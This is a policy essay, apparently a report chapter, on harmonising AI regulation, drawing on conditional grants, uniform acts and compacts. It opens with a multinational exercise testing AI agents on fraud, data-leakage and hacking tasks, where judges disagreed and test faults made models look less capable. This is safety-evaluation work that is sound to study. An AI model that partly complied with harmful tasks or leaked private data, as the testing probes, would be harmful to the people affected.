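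The third and largest joint testing exercise tested AI agents, models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on work by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was not on the list, though some tests used software from its institute.

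In one half of the exercise, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. People and two other AI models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely. The human and machine verdicts differed in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the language and the judging model. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some of the machine judges passed it.

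The human annotators did not always agree either. They differed, for example, over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Two governments could therefore run identical tests on one model and report different pass rates without either making a mistake. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those of the previous exercise, because the models, risks and languages had changed. *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a smaller, later exercise with more realistic tasks, which the Singapore institute helped to run partly to study these disagreements.

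In the other half, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly available models hacking puzzles and varied the conditions. Changing the instructions, removing one tool or doubling the amount of text a model could process made little difference. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. One model's average score fell by about 39 per cent when the testers raised its randomness setting from 0.55 to 1.15.

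Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's on the easier puzzle set. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A fault like this makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is, and a government that accepted the result would make the same mistake.

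The number of attempts could also change a verdict. On the easier puzzles, each model solved about half of the tasks on some tries but not others. If a model can do something dangerous one time in five, a regulator that tries once will probably see it fail, while one that tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once. Before either regulator could rely on the other's report, they would have to agree on the number of attempts and on whether a single success counts.

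The exercise was meant to expose problems of method, and its samples were small. Its results may not carry over to the strongest models, which could make better use of extra computing time. But governments could reduce most of the problems it found by agreeing on tasks, settings and marking rules in advance. For AI evaluations, too, some harmonisation would have to come before mutual recognition.

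### California's clause on federal standards

California's frontier AI law recognizes federal standards only for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and California will treat it as complying as long as it meets that standard. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

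This is safer than the Australian rule because California compares the standards before accepting one and keeps the power to punish. A developer that declares that it will follow the federal standard and then breaks it has violated California law. Even a federal guidance document with no legal force of its own would become binding on a developer that made this declaration. The weakness is that the federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state might not hear of an incident in time to act.

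The clause covers only federal standards, so California could not use it to accept reports made under New York's law, even though New York's deadline is shorter. Incident reporting is also an easy subject for recognition, because officials can compare two deadlines by reading them, whereas they would need access to two tests for biological weapons risk to compare them.

A cautious government could accept another's test results without accepting its approval decisions. In the example with three jurisdictions, A would use C's test results but apply its own limit of 2 points, and only one of the five models would go on sale there. Developers would still pay for only one round of testing. A would have to trust C's laboratory but not C's judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and it could check the laboratory by repeating a few of the tests.

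## Grants that depend on adopting a rule

A conditional grant leaves each legislature legally free to refuse the rule, so its success depends mostly on the size of the grant and on whether the states believe the centre will pay or withhold the money as it has said.

### The drinking age

After the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, more than half the states lowered their drinking ages too. Neighbouring states ended up with different limits, and teenagers drove across the border to drink and then drove home. Congress may not have had the power to set a national drinking age directly, because the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition in 1933, leaves most control over alcohol to the states.

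Congress used highway money to get states to adopt a drinking age of 21. Under the National Minimum Drinking Age Act, signed in July 1984, the Secretary of Transportation had to withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol or possess it in public. The penalty began in October 1986, rose to 10 per cent a year later and is now 8 per cent.

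Many states did not raise their drinking age to 21 until they were about to lose federal money. Texas, Wisconsin, Minnesota and North Carolina did so on 1 September 1986, a month before the first penalties. Ohio, Colorado, Idaho and Montana followed in 1987, South Dakota in April 1988 and Wyoming, the last, in July 1988. A state that raised its age late could still recover the money withheld in the first two years. The original act withheld money for only those two years, and some states planned to lower the age again afterwards, so Congress made the penalty permanent in 1986.

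All fifty states complied with the federal drinking-age act within four years, whereas only 33 had adopted the 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code after a little over three. Louisiana complied by banning people under 21 from buying alcohol, but it still let shops sell it to them. This satisfied the federal act, which covered only purchase and public possession. Louisiana banned those sales in 1995.

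South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the act in court and lost by seven votes to two. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Chief Justice William Rehnquist did not decide whether Congress could impose a drinking age directly. He held that Congress could encourage one with money even if it could not command one, provided that it met several conditions:

- The spending must serve the general welfare, and courts largely defer to Congress on this.
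- Congress must state the condition clearly, so that states know what they are accepting.
- The condition must relate to the purpose of the federal programme.
- It must not require a state to do something unconstitutional, such as discriminating by race.
- The financial pressure must not be so strong that it becomes compulsion.

The dispute was mainly about the third condition. Rehnquist thought a common drinking age served safe travel between states, one of the main purposes of the highway programme. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that the act was a poor fit for that purpose, because it stopped 19-year-olds from drinking even when no car was involved and did nothing about older drunk drivers, who cause most of the accidents. She argued that if such a loose connection were enough, Congress could regulate almost any part of a state's life that touched its roads. Rehnquist's view prevailed,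 and courts have since rarely struck down a grant condition for being unrelated to the programme.

On the last condition, Rehnquist called a loss of 5 per cent "relatively mild encouragement". The Court did not find compulsion in a federal grant until 2012.

### When the threat is too large

The states run Medicaid, the health insurance programme for poor Americans, and the federal government pays most of the cost. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required each state to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 138 per cent of the poverty line. The federal government would pay the whole cost of the newly covered adults at first and 90 per cent from 2020. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered.

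In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that Congress could not threaten to withhold states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the program. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the highway money at stake in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) was less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget, while federal Medicaid funds made up more than 10 per cent of the average state's. A state spending $20 billion a year would lose under $100 million in the first case and over $2 billion in the second. Roberts called the Medicaid threat "a gun to the head" but declined to say where between the two figures compulsion begins.

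Roberts's reasoning rested only partly on size. He also regarded the expansion as in effect a new programme, and thought Congress was making states join it by using money they had long relied on for the old one. In his view, states that signed up for Medicaid in the 1960s could not have known they were accepting this. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting on this point, saw a single programme that Congress had enlarged many times before. She noted that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and replaced it with the larger version, which would have left the states with the same choice.

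The Court let the expansion stand but barred the government from taking existing Medicaid money from states that refused it. This left states with a generous offer, since they would pay at most a tenth of the cost. They accepted it much more slowly than they had adopted the drinking age.

| Year | States that began the expansion | Total, excluding the District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 24 on 1 January, then Michigan and New Hampshire | 26 |
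| 2015 | Pennsylvania, Indiana, Alaska | 29 |
| 2016 | Montana, Louisiana | 31 |
| 2019 | Virginia, Maine | 33 |
| 2020 | Idaho, Utah, Nebraska | 36 |
| 2021 | Oklahoma, Missouri | 38 |
| 2023 | South Dakota, North Carolina | 40 |

In seven of these states (Maine, Idaho, Utah, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota), voters approved the expansion in ballot measures after their governors or legislators had resisted it. Ten states, including Texas, Florida and Georgia, had still not adopted it at the start of 2026. Most had Republican legislatures that cared more about the quarrel over the act than about the money. In 2021 Congress added a two-year bonus for states that joined late, worth more than $1 billion to North Carolina, but it ended the bonus for new joiners from January 2026. Several of the states that did expand have laws that would end the programme or trigger a review of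 it if the federal share fell below 90 per cent.

### What remains when the money stops

The drinking age has never faced that test because the penalty still applies, but the national speed limit has. In January 1974, during the oil crisis, Congress barred the Department of Transportation from approving highway projects in any state with a limit above 55 miles per hour. Every state complied within about two months.

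Passing the law was easy, but enforcing it annoyed drivers every day, especially in the West, where towns are far apart. Montana fined drivers who broke the new limit $5 for wasting a scarce resource, and they could pay the officer on the spot. Congress responded in 1978 by requiring states to show that a rising share of their drivers obeyed the limit, up to 70 per cent, but it later relaxed the target to 50 per cent. By the mid-1980s most drivers on rural interstate highways were going faster than 55, though the limit was still law in every state.

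In 1987 Congress let states raise the speed limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and most soon did. It repealed the funding condition in late 1995, and more than half the states raised limits on some of their roads within about a year. Montana went back to having no numerical daytime limit, only a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, until its supreme court found that rule too vague. Federal money had secured a uniform written rule for two decades but much less uniform behaviour, and the rule did not last long once funding no longer depended on it.

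The drinking age would not necessarily go the same way as the speed limit, because many voters support it and a ban on sales to 20-year-olds inconveniences fewer people than a low speed limit in Montana. The comparison suggests that a grant condition is weakest where state officials have to enforce a rule their voters dislike.

The Common Core, a set of school standards in mathematics and English, shows how temporary funding can encourage states to adopt a common rule. The National Governors Association and the state school chiefs organised the drafting in 2009 and published the standards in June 2010. The federal government was then running Race to the Top, a competition for $4.35 billion from the stimulus package that followed the financial crisis. Applications could earn up to 500 points, including 40 for developing and adopting common standards. To get full credit in the second round,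 a state had to adopt them by 2 August 2010, two months after publication.

More than thirty states did so by about that date. Eventually 45 adopted both sets of standards, and Minnesota adopted only the English ones. Alaska, Nebraska, Texas and Virginia adopted neither. Only eighteen states and the District of Columbia won money in the main competition. Most of the others changed their standards to compete for grants they did not win, although from 2011 the standards also helped them get waivers from an unpopular federal school law.

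A competition can be cheaper than a grant to everyone because the losers adopt the rule without being paid, but it gives them no reason to keep it. In 2014 Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina, none of which had won a Race to the Top grant, passed laws to replace the Common Core. The federal government withdrew Oklahoma's waiver two months after the repeal, then restored it in November, after the state's colleges had certified that its older standards were good enough. Congress ended this kind of pressure in December 2015 by forbidding federal officials to require or encourage the standards. Florida, which had won a grant, replaced them in 2020, years after the money had run out.

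The number of states that left the Common Core depends on what counts as leaving. Arizona and Iowa gave the standards local names, which protected them from critics without changing much of the content. Achieve, an education group that had helped develop the Common Core, examined about two dozen states that had revised the standards by 2017 and found that most had kept the main expectations. Indiana's replacement also looked much like the original. The shared tests fared worse. Membership of PARCC, one of two groups of states with federal money to write common tests, fell from about two dozen in 2011 to roughly half a dozen in 2016. Teachers who had bought textbooks and planned lessons around the standards had reason to keep them, whereas a state could change its test contractor in a year.

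### Paying for reform in Australia and charging for breaches in Canada

Australia's governments agreed in 1995 on a programme of competition reform covering electricity, gas, water, road transport and about 1,800 laws that restricted competition, from taxi licences to egg marketing. The states would have to do most of the work and face most of the voter opposition, while the Commonwealth would receive much of the gain as higher tax revenue. The Commonwealth therefore agreed to share the gain, and paid the states and territories about A$5.7 billion between 1997–98 and 2005–06, divided largely by population.

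The National Competition Council, which also reviewed mutual recognition in 2026, assessed each state's progress and advised the federal treasurer whether to make the full payment, suspend part of it or deduct part of it permanently. The Council did not require every state to adopt the same text. A state could keep a restriction if a proper review showed that it served the public interest, so the states were paid for carrying out reviews as much as for adopting a rule.

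The payments were well under 1 per cent of state revenue, about as mild as the threat in *Dole*. They worked partly because many ministers wanted the reforms anyway and could tell angry farmers or shopkeepers that refusal would cost the state money. The money was not enough where voters cared strongly about an issue. Western Australia lost part of its payments for restricting shop opening hours, but its voters still rejected longer hours in a 2005 referendum. The state also kept its potato marketing monopoly until 2016, ten years after the payments ended. Most other reforms survived because they were hard to undo. Once a government had broken up a state electricity monopoly or let dairy farms close, repealing a statute would not bring the old industry back.

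In Canada, health care is mainly a provincial matter, but the federal government helps to pay for it, and the Canada Health Act of 1984 attaches conditions to the money. If a province lets doctors charge patients extra for insured services, or lets hospitals charge user fees, the federal government must deduct the total of those charges from its transfer to that province.

The act gave provinces three years to end the charges and get their money back. Ottawa withheld about C$245 million from seven provinces and returned all of it after they did so. Ontario's change provoked a doctors' strike in 1986 that lasted more than three weeks. Later deductions have been small. In March 2023 the federal government took back about C$82 million, under 0.2 per cent of a transfer of about C$45 billion, mostly because private clinics had charged patients for scans.

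The act also allows a much larger penalty. If a province breaks one of the act's five broad principles, such as universal coverage, the cabinet may withhold any amount it thinks appropriate, but it has never done so. A minister who used this power would have to choose a figure and defend it against an angry premier, whereas the smaller penalty is mandatory and its amount is calculated. The smaller penalty's weakness is that Ottawa depends largely on provinces to report what patients have paid and has to estimate the rest.

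Automatic deductions may suit AI rules whose breaches officials can count, such as late incident reports or missed audits. They would be much harder to apply to careless testing, where nobody knows the size of the breach.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

The US Congress has also considered using grant conditions to stop states from making AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senate rules keep provisions out of such bills unless they mainly concern spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a grant condition. His version offered states a share of $500 million in new broadband money if they refrained from regulating AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority. By then, state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators had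 objected to the ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

The administration then tried something similar without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Donald Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the Secretary of Commerce until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to connect homes without fast internet service.

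The threat covered only "non-deployment funds", which a state may use for purposes such as teaching people to use the internet once it has paid for construction. Even these were to be withheld only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also told every department to consider making its discretionary grants depend on a state's not having such AI laws, or on its signing a binding agreement not to enforce them while it received the money. Other parts of the order relied on lawsuits and federal agencies:

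| Task in the order | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce to list onerous state laws | 11 March | Not published by late June |
| Commerce to issue the broadband conditions | 11 March | Delayed; states were still waiting for guidance at the end of September |
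| Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws | 11 March | Proposed statement in July |
| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not start by late June, because there was no list |

Most of this record up to June comes from *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The Colorado lawsuit had the clearest effect. Elon Musk's company X.AI sued on 9 April to block the state's law on high-risk AI systems. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court fully blocked enforcement within three days. The legislature, already under pressure from business, then replaced the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that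 the Colorado law had already been repealed when the Federal Trade Commission issued its proposal, which discussed that law and warned companies against altering a model's outputs to comply with laws like it.

The broadband threat was never clearly defined. Five days before the March deadline, the agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), postponed its guidance to review the comments it had received, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June a group of House members complained that states still lacked basic guidance and that their letter from the previous August was still unanswered in mid-May (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026). On 30 June NTIA head Arielle Roth promised the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still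 on hold* (2026).

In September the NTIA opened a new round for homes that earlier rounds had missed and put off other uses of the remaining $21 billion or so (Roll Call, 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*). At the end of the month a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the rest (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

States kept legislating on AI. Governor Hochul signed New York's final RAISE Act sixteen days after the March deadline, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, telling reporters that Illinois was "pretty independent". ABC News reported that legislators across the country, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, when they introduced more than 1,000.

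The threat did influence Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that session, according to *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The firm also describes direct political pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah, which may have mattered more there than broadband money. Bills that legislators decided not to write are hard to count, so the number introduced probably understates the order's influence.

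#### Why the threat changed little

If the $21 billion were divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the programme, each would get $375 million. That is a large sum for a broadband office but a small one for a state treasury. A state would also receive it only once, whereas the drinking-age penalty recurs every year.

Doubt that the money would be withheld weakened the threat further. Suppose legislators saw a one in ten chance that Washington would release the money to other states and deny it to theirs. The expected loss would be $37.5 million, again only once. The one in ten figure is invented, but there were good reasons to think the chance was low. Nobody knew which laws would be on the list. While every state waited for its money, a state without AI laws was no better off than New York, and a condition gives states no reason to comply unless those that do are treated better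 than those that refuse.

The legal basis was also weak. Congress wrote the drinking-age condition into a statute two years before it took effect. It attached no AI condition to the broadband programme in 2021, and in 2025 the Senate had rejected one almost unanimously. States could argue that a president may not add a condition that Congress left out, and that they had no notice of it when they joined. They could also question whether AI safety rules are related to rural internet access, a link that would be harder to show than the one between the drinking age and road safety. Trump's lawyers evidently expected this objection, since the order directed Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws endangered broadband projects.

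A firmer condition in the same programme got further. Under Condition 50, which the NTIA added in late 2025, a state that takes BEAD money may not enforce its own broadband laws against the companies that receive it. Dayen (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that in California the condition would last fourteen years and cover laws not yet passed. It would suspend cheap plans for poor households and rules against slowing some internet traffic. The offer was $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 homes and businesses, or about $5,300 each, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 1 November to decide.

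California accepted the money over the objections of consumer advocates. It also said it still wanted to enforce its rules, as Neenan reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026). Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reports that the federal agency did not change its position. The dispute may end in court. Still, a written condition with a date and a known amount of money at stake got the largest state to sign, whereas the vaguer threat over AI did not persuade New York or Illinois to drop a bill. The administration has since put more of its effort into asking Congress to override state AI laws directly.

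#### Money to prevent a rule and money to adopt one

A state can satisfy a grant condition against AI laws by doing nothing, so no official has to enforce anything. Such a condition is therefore easier to obey than the speed limit was, and it probably works best in states that have not yet legislated, as in Virginia. A governor who has already signed a law and taken credit for it would have to back down publicly. The result would be uniform only in that no state had a rule. This would not solve the problem of the lax state in the Nevada example, because every state would be equally lax.

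Congress could instead pay states that require testing of frontier models. It would need to set the condition, the amount and the starting date in a statute, and use money connected to AI, such as grants for data centres or the electricity grid. Payments would have to continue for as long as the testing requirement was costly. Otherwise states might drop it, as they dropped the 55 mph speed limit soon after Congress stopped requiring it.

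The size of the grant would be harder to get right. Most states have no frontier developer and would accept a small grant to pass a law that barely affects them. California's participation matters most, but it also has the most to lose from a strict rule, and its share of a grant divided by population could easily be too small to persuade it. Paying every state enough to satisfy California would waste most of the money. Congress could avoid this problem by regulating developers directly, and might then use grants to pay state agencies for inspections. Federations whose central government lacks that power cannot avoid it, and neither can international funds that pay countries to comply with a treaty.

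## How often uniform schemes are adopted, altered and abandoned

Most of the schemes described so far are well known, and lawyers tend to write about schemes that did unusually well or badly. Counts across many schemes give a better idea of how a typical one fares. The available counts are fairly good for American uniform acts and Australian uniform legislation, but poor for compacts.

### American uniform acts

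The US Uniform Law Commission has approved more than 300 uniform and model acts since 1892, according to its *Acts Overview*. No state has come close to enacting all of them. Wisconsin, which joined in the Commission's second year, had enacted 135 by 2012 and added ten more acts or amendments by 2018, as Aaron Gary reports in the 2018 edition of *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission*. That is less than half of the total, which also includes many acts that the Commission later gave up. By the mid-1950s, it had replaced, withdrawn or declared obsolete more than fifty of the nearly 140 acts it had approved.

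The range of outcomes is very wide:

| Act and year of approval | Uptake |
|---|---|
| Negotiable Instruments Law, 1896 | Every state |
| Reciprocal Enforcement of Support Act, 1950 | Every state by 1957, some with a similar law of their own |
| Partnership Act, 1914 | Every state but Louisiana |
| Child Custody Jurisdiction and Enforcement Act, 1997 | Every state but one by 2018 |
| Revised Partnership Act, 1997 | About 40 jurisdictions by 2015 |
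| Sales Act, 1906 | 34 states by 1947 |
| Trust Code, 2000 | About two-thirds of the states by 2018 |
| Unclaimed Property Act, 1995 | 19 jurisdictions in 16 years |
| Probate Code, 1969 | Fewer than half of the states had the complete code by 2018 |
| Business Corporation Act, 1928 | Three states, and part of it in a fourth |
| Marital Property Act, 1983 | Wisconsin only |
| Statute of Limitations Act, 1937 | None |

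Most of these figures come from Gary and from Stein (2015), in *Strengthening Federalism*. Historians of the Commission naturally mention its triumphs and its embarrassments, so the table says little about how many acts fall in the middle. For the average, the best evidence is a large study from the 1990s by the law professor Larry Ribstein and the economist Bruce Kobayashi. Summarising its data in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (1999), they reported that acts the Commission sponsored alone had not, on average, won wide adoption. State legislatures passed revisions of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the American Law Institute co-sponsors, almost as a formality. (The sales revision that no state enacted came a few years later.)

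The speed of adoption varies just as much. The 1950 act on child support reached every state in seven years, while the Sales Act took 41 years to reach 34 of the 48 states, as Smythe notes in *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*. Some acts spread quickly at first and then slow down. Eight jurisdictions adopted the 1995 act on unclaimed property, such as forgotten bank accounts, within three years, but only eleven more did so in the next thirteen, according to Georgeson (2019), a firm that advises companies on the subject. The states that want an act most tend to pass it first, so early progress is a poor predictor of how many states will eventually adopt it.

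A state may change the text of a uniform act when enacting it. Georgeson lists five states that had adopted the 2016 revision of the unclaimed property act by 2019, all with changes, and two others that had passed laws it describes only as inspired by the act. The total is therefore five or seven, depending on how much alteration still counts as adoption.

Revisions can also leave two uniform laws in force at once. The 1914 partnership act treated a partnership as a collection of individual partners, while the 1997 act treats it as a separate entity, which can continue more easily when a partner dies or leaves. Eighteen years after the revision, about a quarter of the Commission's 53 member jurisdictions had not adopted it. Both acts had been widely adopted, but states still differed on what a partnership is.

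### Whether states choose the acts worth having

A low adoption count is a failure only if the act was worth adopting. Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, tried to find out whether states can tell which acts are. They used cost-benefit analysis to judge which of the Commission's proposals covered areas where uniformity would be worthwhile, and compared the results with what state legislatures had done. Uniformity saves firms the expense of learning many laws and lets courts in different states draw on one another's decisions, but it stops states from experimenting and from fitting the law to local needs.

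States mostly adopted the acts for which uniformity looked worthwhile. But the Commission also proposed many acts for which uniformity did not look worthwhile, and its influence got some of them enacted. Ribstein and Kobayashi concluded that relying on federal law or a central drafting body to produce uniformity may often be "both unnecessary and perverse".

They thought much useful uniformity would arise without the Commission, because states copy each other's successful statutes or borrow a model from a private group. In their data, the American Bar Association's model law on limited liability companies produced more uniformity over the period they studied than the Commission's act on the same subject. The spread of California's frontier AI law to New York and Illinois is another example of this spontaneous uniformity. By 2002, according to Linarelli's *Uniform Laws and Uniform Lawmaking*,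 a significant American literature in law and economics also questioned the merit of uniform lawmaking, and a European one had followed.

The weak point in the 1996 study is how it sorts fields by whether uniformity is worthwhile. That is partly a matter of opinion, and Ribstein and Kobayashi strongly favoured letting states compete. In 1999 they wrote that their data seemed to imply that states would widely adopt the uniform act on software contracts, because it covered the sort of transaction for which uniformity is worthwhile. They nevertheless expected it to do badly, since it was controversial and had lost its place in the Uniform Commercial Code. Only two states enacted it, so their prediction was right, but a prediction based on the economic category alone would have been wrong.

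Their conclusion also assumes that the parties can choose which state's law governs them. A software buyer and seller can do this in their contract, so one good statute can serve the whole country even if the other 49 states never copy it. The assumption does not hold for frontier AI, because the victims of an attack that a badly tested model made possible have no contract with the developer.

Ribstein and Kobayashi were pessimistic that uniform acts would curb laws that let a state's residents impose costs on people elsewhere. They argued that a legislature that gains from such a law has the same reason to refuse a uniform act forbidding it. They thought federal law would be the most complete answer, though it has problems of its own. So the finding that states adopt what is worthwhile applies mainly to coordination problems.

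### Australia

Guzyal Hill, whose study of parliamentary scrutiny in Western Australia appeared earlier, has also examined 84 sets of Australian uniform acts. Hill (2020), in *Categories of the ‘Art of the Impossible’*, divided them by how they came to be uniform, or did not:

- In 31 sets (37 per cent), uniformity came in small steps, sometimes over decades.
- Sixteen sets (19 per cent) were uniform from the start and stayed so, because some event had briefly made agreement easy.
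- Fourteen (17 per cent) depended on a practical compromise, such as a bare outline statute or a transfer of powers, in fields where the governments needed uniformity but found it very hard to agree.
- In the other 23 (27 per cent), jurisdictions held firm views about keeping their differences.

Australian company law moved to a national scheme in small steps over more than a century. The colonies passed separate companies acts from 1863, every state and territory enacted a broadly common act between 1961 and 1963, and the Commonwealth took over in 2001. Counter-terrorism law moved much faster, with the states agreeing to refer the necessary powers to the Commonwealth within months of the September 2001 attacks.

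At most 61 of the 84 sets, or 73 per cent, therefore reached some lasting uniformity, and only 16 did so at once. Hill had to judge which theory of policymaking best explained each set, and another researcher might classify some differently. The database includes only schemes that reached legislation.

Uniformity also varies by area of law. Hill's *How does the area of law predict the prospects of harmonisation?* uses the same 84 sets and finds high uniformity in commercial and corporate law, in laws on government itself, and in energy and resources. Uniformity was lowest in child protection, road transport and criminal law. Companies that trade across borders press for one commercial law, whereas voters and police forces have their own views on crime. Frontier AI developers want one set of rules, as banks do, but a duty to prevent catastrophic misuse is close to criminal law, and governments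 may disagree about how much risk to tolerate.

Road transport is some evidence that the legal method does not decide the outcome. Its best-known scheme, the Heavy Vehicle National Law, is an applied law, but Western Australia and the Northern Territory stayed out of it.

Hill, Sebastian and Bar-Siman-Tov (2023), in *Modelling sustainable uniformity of the Australian national uniform legislation through ordinal regression*, studied the 69 reforms they considered most significant, using a statistical method for ranked outcomes such as low, medium and high uniformity. They found that the choice among referrals, applied laws, model laws and mixtures of these did not by itself explain lasting uniformity. They advise governments to fund a national regulator, get most of the nine jurisdictions (the Commonwealth, six states and two territories) to join, and seek the backing of National Cabinet,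 where the heads of government meet. They also advise preparing for a second round of reform, since the first text will need changing.

These findings may not show what causes uniformity. Governments set up a national regulator when they already agree on a good deal, so the agreement could explain both the regulator and the uniformity. Wide uptake is almost part of the definition of uniformity. Sixty-nine cases are also few for separating several factors that tend to occur together, and National Cabinet dates only from 2020. The negative finding is stronger, because a legal method that reliably kept laws uniform whatever the subject and politics should have stood out even in a sample of this size.

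The method seems to affect speed, judging by the dates of the acts in Hill's notes. Seven of the eight states and territories passed new commercial arbitration acts between 2010 and 2013, and the Australian Capital Territory followed in 2017. Acts on the registration of births, deaths and marriages took from 1995 to 2003 to pass in all eight. By contrast, all eight passed legislation in 2011 and 2012 that moved business names to a national register. A referral comes with a start date for the national law, and a state that misses it leaves its own businesses outside the system.

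#### Reading a gap in the list

A jurisdiction missing from a list of uniform acts has not necessarily refused to join. In 2009, New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland, South Australia and Tasmania each passed an act referring industrial relations to the Commonwealth. Western Australia chose not to, and some of its private employers, such as sole traders, remain under state law. The two territories had nothing to refer, because the Commonwealth can legislate for them directly and its law already applied there. Five of the eight jurisdictions passed acts, but the national law covers private employers generally in seven.

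The reverse mistake is also possible, because a state may pass an act but rewrite much of its text. Anyone counting Australian schemes therefore has to check what law is in force in each place. After that correction, Western Australia is most often missing from the schemes described here.

### Compacts

States made only 36 interstate compacts before 1921, and all but one settled boundaries or divided land between neighbours, according to APHSA (2025), an association of state human services agencies. By 2022 more than 250 were in force, on subjects from child placement to water and professional licensing (*Developments in Interstate Compact Law and Practice 2022*). Membership ranges from two to all fifty states, as in the compact on schooling for military children. In 2022 Massachusetts became the fiftieth state to join a compact under which states recognise each other's suspensions of hunting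 and fishing licences.

Recent compacts on professional licences have spread quickly. Kansas became the seventh state to join the social work compact in April 2024 (National Association of Social Workers, *Interstate Licensure Compact*), and thirty had joined by November 2025 (Groshong, *Update on the Social Work Compact*, 2025). The nursing compact, which dates from 1999 (*Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts*), had about 25 members after fifteen years. Later compacts could copy its design, and the national bodies that promote them had learned how to lobby legislatures. But states can join a compact well before it is ready to process applicants. When the thirtieth state had joined, the social work commission had only just chosen the data system it needed to do so.

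Compacts should diverge less than model laws because a state cannot adapt a compact's clauses to local concerns, as the Interstate Commission for Juveniles' *Compacts Are Not Uniform Laws Because of Their Contractual Nature* explains. But compacts are difficult to change when the members themselves want to.

In 2022 Virginia and Louisiana enacted amendments to compacts that other members had not yet passed, and Maryland had to reconcile its version of amendments to the Potomac River compact with Virginia's. The military children's compact contains a clerical error, and because every state and the District of Columbia belong, its commission had to plan how to get 51 legislatures to correct it. When a new text replaced the whole nursing compact in 2018, Rhode Island did not pass it in time and was outside the compact for more than five years.

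Nobody seems to have counted withdrawals across all compacts, but two well-documented compacts have very different records. The insurance compact began work in 2006 and has more than forty members. It lost its first, South Carolina, in 2022. The tax compact started with seven states, as PwC notes, and has lost at least six members since. The insurance compact gives insurers a single approval for many states, while members of the tax compact could ignore its commission. ERIC, a looser scheme for voter rolls, lost nine of roughly thirty members.

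A low withdrawal rate across all 250 compacts would offer little reassurance about AI, because the relevant compacts are those that impose a continuing burden on members for the benefit of other states, and they are a small part of the total. A boundary compact requires nothing more of either state once the line is drawn, so there is little to withdraw from. Water compacts divide something that each member would rather divide than fight over.

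### The schemes nobody launched

All these counts leave out uniform laws that were never proposed because they were expected to fail. One reason is the Commission's policy, quoted by Gary, of avoiding politically divisive subjects. Ribstein and Kobayashi observed that drafting committees are also reluctant to include provisions that states will reject. An act may therefore be widely adopted because its drafters left out the provisions that would have changed the law most.

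Suppose, as an invented example, that somebody wants a uniform law on each of 100 subjects. Forty are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of wide adoption, and sixty are hard, with a 20 per cent chance. If sponsors take up all the easy subjects and only ten of the hard ones, they can expect to succeed on 38 of the 50 (36 + 2), or 76 per cent. If they tried all 100, the expected rate would be 48 per cent. A planner who relied on the published 76 per cent when taking up another hard subject would overestimate its chance of success nearly fourfold. Costly safety rules for a rich and mobile industry belong with the hard subjects.

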